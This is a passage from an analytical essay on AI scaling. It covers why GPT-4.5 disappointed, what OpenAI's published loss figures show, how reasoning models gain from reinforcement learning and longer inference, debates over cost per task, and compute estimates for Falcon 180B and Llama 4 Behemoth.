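GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, often by a wide margin. It did far worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model, in mathematics but far better on factual questions, where it also beat o1, a larger reasoning model that scored 47%. This is roughly what one would expect if pre-training mainly adds knowledge and reasoning training mainly helps with problems that take many steps. The coding results fit this explanation less well, since GPT-4.5 and o3-mini each scored higher on one of the two tests.

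The price made the comparison worse. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025) lists what OpenAI charged developers per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | $75.00 | $150.00 |
| o1 | $15.00 | $60.00 |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10.00 |

GPT-4.5 cost developers 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 15 times as much per output token. The price gap with o1 was smaller, and smaller still per answer, because developers also pay for the tokens a reasoning model generates before it answers.

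OpenAI had tried to lower expectations. Sam Altman, its chief executive, warned that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks" but said there was "a magic to it". According to *Pre-training isn't dead*, the launch video did not help, because it drew attention to the model's small gains over GPT-4o and its losses to o3-mini, which was 50 times cheaper. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet* said the model was, or at least seemed, "underwhelming", and that people were asking, among other things, why OpenAI had waited more than a year to release a model that was not state of the art. You told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and regarded this as "a big disaster".

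OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* similarly reports that safety tests found no significant increase in risk compared with existing models. The blog post *On GPT-4.5* notes that the ratings for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously were low, down from medium for the reasoning models. It also objects to OpenAI's statement that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, since the company had never trained a larger one.

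When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it said it might not keep the model in its API, the interface developers use to access its models, because GPT-4.5 needed so much compute to run. About six weeks later, it announced that it would withdraw the model from the API.

### OpenAI's account of the run

OpenAI's engineers said in their conversation about the run that no single cluster of chips was large enough, so they had to train across several at once. Tootoonchian said this was at the edge of what their software could handle. Training was much slower than planned at first, and sped up when the engineers fixed several faults partway through. Slow training delays a model and raises its cost, but it doesn't by itself make the model worse.

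They said that OpenAI had mostly been short of compute up to GPT-4, but became "much more data bound" with GPT-4.5, at least for some kinds of data. They expected future progress to come from many small improvements in how much a model learns from the same text, 10% here and 20% there.

The engineers said that the loss had again scaled predictably, and that lower loss had again made the model more intelligent in ways that were hard to pin down, such as common sense and a feel for nuance. People have nonetheless quoted them as admitting that scaling had stopped working. The engineers preferred loss to benchmarks because, as Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* summarises the argument, a model that predicts unseen data well must have discovered structure in it. Their favourite test data was OpenAI's own code, which is not on the internet, so the model could not have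 memorised it. Outsiders could not check any of this at the time because OpenAI did not publish the loss.

### The loss figures published in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposed loss as a common measure of progress for AI companies and included OpenAI's own loss values. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that these values cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on OpenAI's code. Anthropic's chief science officer responded two weeks after OpenAI's paper in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan agreed that loss was an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit.

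Kaplan's argument relied on comparing OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reported the main figures, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an AI-written Japanese news summary, gives the same scores with a loss for each model:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
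| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

The losses are for the base models, before post-training. GPT-4.5 clearly has the lowest loss of the four, and it scores 10 points above GPT-4o. But o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140, so post-training added 10 points in about eight months, as many as OpenAI gained from its larger training run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in the same week as GPT-4.5 and scored 3 points higher, although Anthropic has said that it cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

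The scores look sound, although Kaplan picked these examples to argue against a limit based on loss alone and Anthropic calculates the index itself. Epoch AI's public index puts o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, close to Anthropic's figures.

There is more reason to be careful with the losses. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) relays a concern that the company may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer with longer tokens raises the loss per token, so an uncorrected change could hide some of GPT-4o's progress over GPT-4. The concern matters less for comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and o3, which came after the change.

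### Was the drop in loss too small?

GPT-4.5's loss was 0.876, compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o. This means GPT-4.5 was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.40 equally likely tokens, and GPT-4o as if it were choosing among 2.47. By Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's fit, the loss of OpenAI's models fell by only about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026, so a drop of 0.028 is worth about 15 months of progress at that pace.

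OpenAI's 0.028 drop in loss is also close to what a scaling law predicts. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with GPT-4's estimated compute and the best split between model size and data has 0.080 of avoidable loss. Ten times the compute lowers this to 0.053, a drop of 0.027. The match is partly luck, because the formula describes loss on DeepMind's text, not on OpenAI's code, and because GPT-4o stands in for GPT-4. Still, it suggests that a drop of a few hundredths was normal for a tenfold increase in compute.

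The same formula gives a drop of 0.11 between GPT-3 and GPT-4, about four times as large. This is partly because compute grew 65-fold in that step instead of tenfold. It is also because GPT-3 was trained on far too little text for its size. GPT-4 fixed that, so GPT-4.5 could not gain from it again. Even a hundredfold increase in compute over GPT-4 would have lowered the loss by only 0.045, so people who expected another leap like GPT-4's were expecting too much, unless small reductions in loss had become more valuable.

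*Pre-training isn't dead* had tested the model against a trend in 2025, using benchmark scores instead of loss. It fitted a curve to eight Llama 3 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, which Meta released within eight months and presumably trained with similar methods. GPT-4.5 scored at or above what the curve predicted for ten times GPT-4's compute. This is encouraging for pre-training but not strong evidence, because GPT-4.5 was newer than the Llama models and may have had better data and post-training, which would have raised its scores regardless of compute. One reader objected that such comparisons are hard to interpret without the base models. OpenAI's loss figures largely avoid this problem, since post-training doesn't affect them.

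### Why it disappointed

The data shortage would be the most troubling explanation for believers in scaling, because it would also limit the next model. OpenAI's engineers clearly encountered the shortage. But if it had badly damaged GPT-4.5, the loss should have fallen noticeably less than the formula predicts, and it did not. A moderate effect is still possible. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's chart as support for the title's claim, but would like to see the losses plotted against training FLOP. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell what loss each model should have had for its compute.

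Many people also compared GPT-4.5 with the wrong model. They had judged GPT-4 against GPT-3.5, but they judged GPT-4.5 against two years of improvements to GPT-4, including GPT-4 Turbo, several versions of GPT-4o and the first reasoning models. One commenter on *On GPT-4.5* speculated that models like GPT-4o might already have used four or five times GPT-4's compute, which would make the newest step only three- or fourfold. Even a tenfold step would have been hard to see in a comparison with GPT-4o.

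Ordinary users may hardly have noticed the difference. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o in 57% to 63% of cases, depending on the type of question, where 50% would mean no preference. This is a modest advantage for a model that cost 15 to 30 times as much. But these preferences are a weak measure of capability, because many everyday questions are easy enough for both models to answer well.

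The best-supported explanation for GPT-4.5's poor showing against its rivals is that it had so little reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that most language models before late 2024 used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Its illustrative figures for GPT-4.5 are $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. With the new reasoning methods, a model with the same $2 million of post-training could match GPT-4.5's overall performance with only $20 million of pre-training. Epoch AI calls this tenfold saving in pre-training a rough estimate from limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark. But the estimate is consistent with the AECI scores, in which reasoning training raised o1 above GPT-4.5 even though o1's base model was no better than GPT-4o.

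OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training, and might have got a better model than o3. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too long or used too much compute for experiments when competition was intense. So the release was not a test of what a model of that size could do with the methods OpenAI was already using on smaller ones.

The evidence therefore suggests that GPT-4.5 was only moderately better than GPT-4o because the step in scale was small, and that it did worse than o1 and o3 because it had little reinforcement learning. Its loss fell about as much as it should have, so "scaling failed" is wrong as a description of the loss. The phrase was a fair description of the economics in early 2025, when another tenfold increase in pre-training was among the more expensive ways to improve a model.

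Ranking models by compute would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above o3. Epoch AI believes that o3 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, well below GPT-4.5's, yet o3 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on AECI. Ranking them by loss would have given the same wrong order. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to set a minimum for its capability but not a maximum.

### The wall that wasn't there

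GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm the reports of late 2024 that pre-training had hit a wall, and OpenAI strengthened that belief by training GPT-5 with less compute. Others thought pre-training had only paused. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that "pre-training isn't dead" and was only on hold until the easy gains from reasoning ran out. Josh You added that the companies needed time to build larger data centres, and he did not expect the next scale-up in pre-training, to 10^27 FLOP, before 2027.

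Later loss data count against the idea of a wall, since the loss began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026 than before. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pre-training had barely advanced from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except in GPT-4.5. The plateau people saw in 2025 was therefore real, but it reflected what OpenAI chose to train.

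## o1, o3 and GPT-5: gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In September 2024, five months before GPT-4.5 came out, OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model. Over the following year, the best models' scores rose more than twice as fast as before, although most of those models used little more training compute than GPT-4. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, yet it scores 12 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which at first made up a tiny share of training compute, and from longer reasoning when the models are used, which training compute doesn't include.

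### How a model learns to reason

A reasoning model starts out as an ordinary pre-trained model. The developer then needs a large set of problems whose answers a program can check. As The Decoder explains in an article on o3, the approach works especially well in programming and mathematics, where a solution is clearly right or wrong. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem. Each consists of a chain of thought, which is the reasoning written out step by step, and a final answer.
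2. A program checks each answer, for instance by running the model's code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of better-than-average attempts more probable and those of the others less probable.

In a widely used version called GRPO, the size of the adjustment depends on

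advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If the model solves a problem in two of eight attempts, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. This kind of reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already sometimes gets right, which is one reason pre-training still matters.

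A model can learn to reason without being shown how. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one failed. Full training recipes usually have more stages. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists four from open models: fine-tuning on example solutions, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, fine-tuning on selected outputs, and reinforcement learning on tasks of all kinds.

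Reinforcement learning can take a modest amount of compute. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and learning from it takes another 6. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* cites an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, an open model with scores close to o1's, generated about 2 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning. With 37 billion active parameters, that makes 8 × (37 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's own figure is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or a fifth of the compute used to pre-train the base model.

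### Spending compute on the answer

A trained reasoning model also writes a chain of thought before it replies to a user. A chain 30 times as long takes at least 30 times as much compute.

Another way to use more compute on an answer is to let the model try many times. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each. Taking the most common answer out of 64 raised this to 83%, and letting a scoring program choose among 1,000 raised it to 93%. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 for programming contests. It scored 213 points on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with 50 submissions per problem, and 362 points, enough for a gold medal, with 10,000. The model's training compute was the same for both results, so a forecast based on training compute could not have predicted the difference.

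Even with one attempt per problem, o1 was far ahead of GPT-4o:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| Codeforces programming contests (human percentile) | 11th | 62nd | 89th |

The improvement was uneven. On MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, o1 gained only about 3 points, and OpenAI's testers did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o for some kinds of writing.

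### The o1 charts

OpenAI published two charts with o1 that became the main public evidence on how reasoning models scale. Both have accuracy on AIME on the vertical axis. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of reinforcement-learning compute in one and of inference-time compute in the other. In each, the points lie close to a straight line:

accuracy = starting level + slope × log₁₀(compute)

OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but the spacing shows that each covers about a factor of 100. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, used this to compare the slopes, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises the result. Increasing inference compute 100-fold raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. On average, a tenfold increase therefore added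 about 30 percentage points for inference and 17 for training.

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord stresses that because the horizontal axis is logarithmic, each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the cost. A straight line on such a chart therefore looks like steady progress even though each gain costs much more than the last. The lines also can't continue forever, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

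### Ten times more reinforcement learning

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, four months after the full version of o1. OpenAI (2025) said it had added an "order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning" and still saw clear gains. Read literally, this would mean OpenAI used ten times as much total compute to train o3 as it did to train o1.

It almost certainly refers to reinforcement learning alone. Epoch AI points to a chart from o3's launch in which the earliest version of o1 scored about 25% on AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with a ten-thousandth of o3's total training compute would have been hopeless at competition mathematics, so the chart makes sense only if all the versions had already been through full pre-training.

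OpenAI has never disclosed how much reinforcement learning either model had. Epoch AI assumes that for o1 and the other early models in the series, it used between 1% and 30% of the compute of the base model, presumably GPT-4o. Figures for other reasoning models do little to narrow that range. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning, less than 1% of its base model's pre-training compute, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 10^20 FLOP. Both have impressive scores, but both had first learned from reasoning that stronger models had written, so they are weak evidence of how much the first reasoning models needed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that all companies were still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains.

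GPT-4o scores 129 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and o1 scores 143, though o1 used at most 30% more training compute if Epoch AI's range is right. At the pace of earlier models, that 14-point gain would have taken more than two years. The step from o1 to o3 used ten times as much reinforcement learning but added only 4 points, less than the smaller amount used for o1 had added.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

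Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training if OpenAI had kept to its old pattern of a hundredfold increase per generation. OpenAI has not published a figure, but Epoch AI estimates that all of GPT-5's training used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 2.4 times GPT-4's compute and a twentieth of what the old pattern would have required.

GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though the exact figure for each model is less certain. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit format, this gives between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so even the low end is more than double the estimate for GPT-5. An older Epoch AI list gives only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, which would nearly eliminate the difference, but that figure was inferred from benchmark scores,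 a method that underestimates compute for models that score poorly for their size. Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models such as o1 and o3, because their scores also depend on inference-time compute. Outsiders therefore lost one way to estimate training compute as it became a worse guide to scores.

In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 had a smaller training budget because, with reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute and cost far less. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, as in Epoch AI's illustration, tripling pre-training compute would add $400 million, while tripling post-training compute would add $4 million. A company with limited chips and a rival to catch would choose to scale post-training.

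The argument also relies on a tenfold saving in pre-training for the same performance, which lowers the total in the example from $202 million to $22 million. These dollar amounts only illustrate the ratio. Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than the roughly $500 million it estimates for xAI's Grok 4.

The factor of ten comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which calculates it in three steps:

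1. Fit an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's ordinary models.
2. Find the point on the curve that matches the score of a reasoning model, such as o1. This is the compute an ordinary model would have needed.
3. Divide it by the compute of the model that the reasoning model presumably started from, such as GPT-4o.

For o1 on GPQA Diamond, the factor is about 9. Across the benchmarks and models Epoch AI tried, it ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of 10.

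The range is this wide partly because there was so little data. The calculation was possible only for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and outsiders have to guess which base model each reasoning model was built from (o3 may have started from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o). Better pre-training methods could have distorted the curve, and test questions may have leaked. The gain also depends on the task. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks where Epoch AI could compare pairs of models, and it did little for creative writing or for guessing where a photograph was taken.

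More importantly, the factor of ten is only partly a saving. The reasoning model reaches its score in part by generating much more text when it answers, which moves some of the compute from training to use.

Epoch AI suggests several reasons why OpenAI didn't give GPT-5 both a larger base model and the new training. It thinks OpenAI was short of experimental compute and of time, since OpenAI was losing to Anthropic in coding and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. It also mentions that good problems are hard to collect in sufficient numbers, and that large models are slow to train this way because they must generate all their own attempts. These reasons are plausible, but they are an outsider's reconstruction, and OpenAI could have made the same choice because it wanted a model that was cheaper to serve.

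Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Much of it went into experiments, so GPT-5's smaller final run doesn't mean that the model was cheaper to develop. Someone who tracked only the final training run would have seen a decline and missed the strong growth in OpenAI's total research compute.

GPT-5 was an extreme case of a common pattern. In a note to the same article, Epoch AI says that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, or 56-fold over that period, but they mostly didn't produce the best models.

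### Did progress speed up?

Since the best models' compute grew so slowly, a forecaster who relied on it would have expected slow progress after GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had in fact become faster, using four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- METR's measure of task length, on a logarithmic scale;
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks;
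- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. It fitted them to only the early data, checked how well they predicted the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. This is a better test than checking which curve fits all the data best, because a flexible curve can fit the past well and still forecast badly.

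Progress sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the data best overall. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year on the capabilities index since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

The evidence for an acceleration is strong, but its shape and cause are less clear. Several other accelerating curves fit about as well as the two lines, so the data can't yet distinguish a one-time speedup from growth that keeps getting faster. Reinforcement learning, longer answers and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, and Epoch AI could not separate their effects.

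WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line fit its results best. Models get only five attempts at each of its problems and no outside tools, and developers haven't trained them for such conditions. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. Still, the three measures that sped up all focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress may not have accelerated as much on work that a program can't check.

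### Paying once or paying at every use

A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but it pays for inference with every answer. If reasoning models are better mainly because they write more, extending their gains could become too expensive.

Epoch AI tried to separate the effects of reasoning training and longer reasoning using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning. It assumed that the model was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. On that assumption, the two contributed about equally to the gain. But even without extended reasoning, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so part of the gain credited to training came from longer answers.

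Ord compared the two models at equal length to correct for this. By his calculation, longer reasoning accounts for 82% of the improvement on MATH Level 5, 63% on GPQA Diamond and 92% on a mock AIME. The correction is reasonable, though it relies on a single pair of models. The split is also somewhat artificial, because the training taught the model to use long chains of thought well.

Ord also argues that reinforcement learning scales poorly. In the o1 charts, the slope for reinforcement learning is half that for inference-time compute, so matching the effect of 100 times more inference would take 100² = 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The first few tenfold increases added little to the total cost of training because they started from almost nothing. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, every further tenfold increase multiplies that total. Ord concluded in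 October 2025 that the cheap gains were nearly over, and that most further progress from compute would have to come from longer, more expensive answers.

Epoch AI accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but doubts the factor of 10,000. That figure comes from a handful of points plotted on axes without numbers. A better algorithm can also change the slope. In one published comparison at a much smaller scale, a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small share of the budget.

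The frontier on the capabilities index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 162 in June 2026, about as fast as before. This is evidence against a general slowdown, but weaker evidence against Ord's claim about reinforcement learning, because the index doesn't show what caused the gains.

### What a task costs

METR's tests are one of the few places where outsiders can compare a model's performance with its cost per task. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used a METR chart of the longest task each model could complete half the time on a given budget. Multiplying Ord's hourly rates by the length of the task gives these budgets:

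| Model | Length of task for a person | Cost per hour of human work | Budget per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | about $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |

A human software engineer costs about $120 an hour on the same chart. By these figures, GPT-5 cost about 25 times as much for tasks less than three times as long, and o3 at its limit cost more than a human engineer. Ord takes this as moderate evidence that METR's trend depends partly on unsustainable spending, but warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates based on o1 and may be several times too high.

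Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagrees. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, he separates two reasons why models use more compute per task. The first is that they spend more on the same task, relative to what a person would cost. The second is that they now take on larger tasks, which cost more whether a person or a model does them. Only the first brings AI closer to being too expensive to use. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the second kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but he illustrated the point with invented data.

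A later analysis from Redwood Research tested the idea on METR's records. For each model, it divided the cost of successful runs on tasks near the limit of the model's ability by the cost of a person doing the same work. The ratio was roughly 3% for the latest models and showed no upward trend across generations. Capping spending at 1/32 of the human cost hardly slowed progress, and the length of task that models could handle still doubled about every three months.

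Ord and Redwood Research get such different numbers from similar data because they measure different costs. Ord's figure is the budget a user must allow for every task so that the model can reach its full range, including the few very long tasks that use most of the money. Redwood Research measured the cost of successful runs, and the median for GPT-5 on tasks of one to two hours was $1.29.

Redwood Research's measure is closer to what a business would pay, and it covers more and newer models. It has its own bias, because models may succeed mainly on cheap tasks. Counting failed runs noticeably raised the cost for o1 and o3, but there was still no upward trend across models. Redwood Research has the better evidence on the narrow question of whether recent gains were unaffordable.

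The cost of reaching a given level of performance also falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million for the same score in December. Each token had become more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year, but cautions that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small distilled models that account for some of the decline.

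### What is left for training compute to predict

The dispute affects what forecasters need to know besides total training compute. If Ord is right, the same model's capability would depend on how much is spent on each answer, so forecasters would need to know what customers will pay. If Redwood Research is right, most of the gain is in the model itself and came from how its developer trained it. Training compute could then still be a useful indicator, but only if forecasters knew how much of it went into reinforcement learning and how well the developer used it.

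Training compute still matters when models reason for longer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that models with more training compute score higher at any inference budget. A model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much inference to reach the same score, and beyond a certain length extra tokens stop helping.

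Total training compute was an especially bad guide in 2024 and 2025 because reinforcement learning was growing from such a small base. Suppose it starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold three times:

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pre-training | Total compute (pre-training = 1) | Increase in the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.10 | 9% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 82% |
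| 1,000% | 11.00 | 5.5-fold |

The first tenfold increase would not show up in any outside estimate, the second would be well within the usual error, and only the third would stand out. In May 2025, Epoch AI predicted that reinforcement learning compute could catch up with the rest of training within about a year. After that, it said, reinforcement learning could grow no faster than total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year at the time of the prediction. For the same reason, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

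## Falcon 180B, Llama 4 and Grok: large training runs and what they bought

OpenAI's reasoning models improved a great deal with little extra training compute. Three other well-funded developers have a reputation for disappointing results from very large training runs, but only one of the models concerned, Falcon 180B, clearly did worse than its compute suggested. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon in 2023. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in 2025 but never released it, and the model used less compute than its size implied. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in the same year after the largest training run in Epoch AI's database, and the model led a widely used independent ranking for about a month.

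### Falcon 180B

Falcon 180B has 180 billion parameters and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released less than two months earlier, trained on 2 trillion. The 6ND rule gives

Falcon 180B: 6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 2 70B: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Falcon therefore used 4.5 times as much compute. This estimate is consistent with The Decoder's report that training took about 7 million chip-hours, on up to 4,096 chips at once. If the chips were NVIDIA A100s, which peak at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the run reached 48% utilisation, which is high but plausible.

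The extra compute gave Falcon only a small lead over Llama 2 on Hugging Face's leaderboard, then the main ranking of open models, which averaged several benchmarks. Falcon scored 68.74 and Llama 2 scored 67.35, according to KDnuggets' *Fasten Your Seatbelt* (2023), so Falcon was the best open pre-trained model by just 1.4 points. Mertens and colleagues' regression predicts that 4.5 times the compute would raise a model's MMLU-Pro score from 50% to 63%, or to 58% with the flatter slope they found for larger models. The leaderboard used other tests, so the comparison is rough, but Falcon's gain looks small by either estimate.

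Unlike Gopher, Falcon was trained on enough text for its size. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes it as the first publicly documented model of GPT-3's size to follow DeepMind's Chinchilla advice. The institute trained it on 19 tokens per parameter without repeating any data. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 1.930 for Falcon and 1.965 for Llama 2 70B. That difference of 0.035 is larger than the one between Gopher and Chinchilla, whose MMLU scores differed by 7.6 points. With equally good data and training, Falcon should have beaten Llama 2 70B comfortably.

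The most likely cause is the data. About 85% of it came from RefinedWeb, a filtered web dataset that the institute built, and the rest included technical papers, conversations and some code. Li and colleagues later found that a better filter for web text could improve a model more than doubling its compute would. But Meta did not publish the mix of data behind Llama 2, so nobody outside the company can check how much of the missing gain the data explains.

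Falcon looks better against a wider range of models. The Decoder placed it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, depending on the task, and the Falcon paper reports that it nearly matched the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 when the prompt contained one worked example. Falcon's compute was 12 times GPT-3's and about a fifth of GPT-4's, so a forecaster who knew only those figures would have placed it in roughly the right range. The forecast would have failed only in the comparison with Llama 2, a close rival that was 2.5 times smaller and therefore much cheaper to run.

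### Llama 4 Behemoth

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which was still training. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives Behemoth nearly 2 trillion parameters in total. It is a mixture of experts with 288 billion active parameters, and Meta's training data came to more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth processed 30 trillion, then

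C = 6 × (288 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The token count is the weak part of this estimate because Meta gave it for the overall data mixture, not for Behemoth. The newsletter article *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* gives 40 trillion tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. With those counts, Behemoth's training compute would be between 3.8 × 10^25 and 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated more than three times GPT-4's compute, which is in the upper part of that range.

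Meta also reported that it trained Behemoth on 32,000 chips, each doing 390 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP takes 48 days. This was about 20% of an H100's peak speed in the 8-bit number format Meta used. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's chips had done 376 to 425 trillion operations a second in the slower 16-bit format, so switching to 8-bit did not increase the computation each chip did per second.

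By these figures, Behemoth used only 37% more training compute than Llama 3.1 405B, although its 2 trillion parameters were about five times as many. Someone who looked only at compute would have predicted a modest improvement, since by the same regression as before, an increase of that size takes a model from 50% to 53% on MMLU-Pro. Meta expected more from each FLOP, because it said that a mixture of experts is better than an ordinary model trained with the same amount of compute.

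Meta called Behemoth one of the world's smartest language models and said it beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. GPT-4.5 probably used about five times as much compute, so if the claim is right, Behemoth was unusually efficient on those tests. But Meta claimed the lead only among models without reasoning training, and OpenAI's small o3-mini had already beaten GPT-4.5 on such tests. Meta also ran the tests itself, and outsiders never had access to the model to check the results. Another reason for caution is that the rating Meta advertised for Maverick in the same announcement, from LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, belonged to an "experimental chat version".

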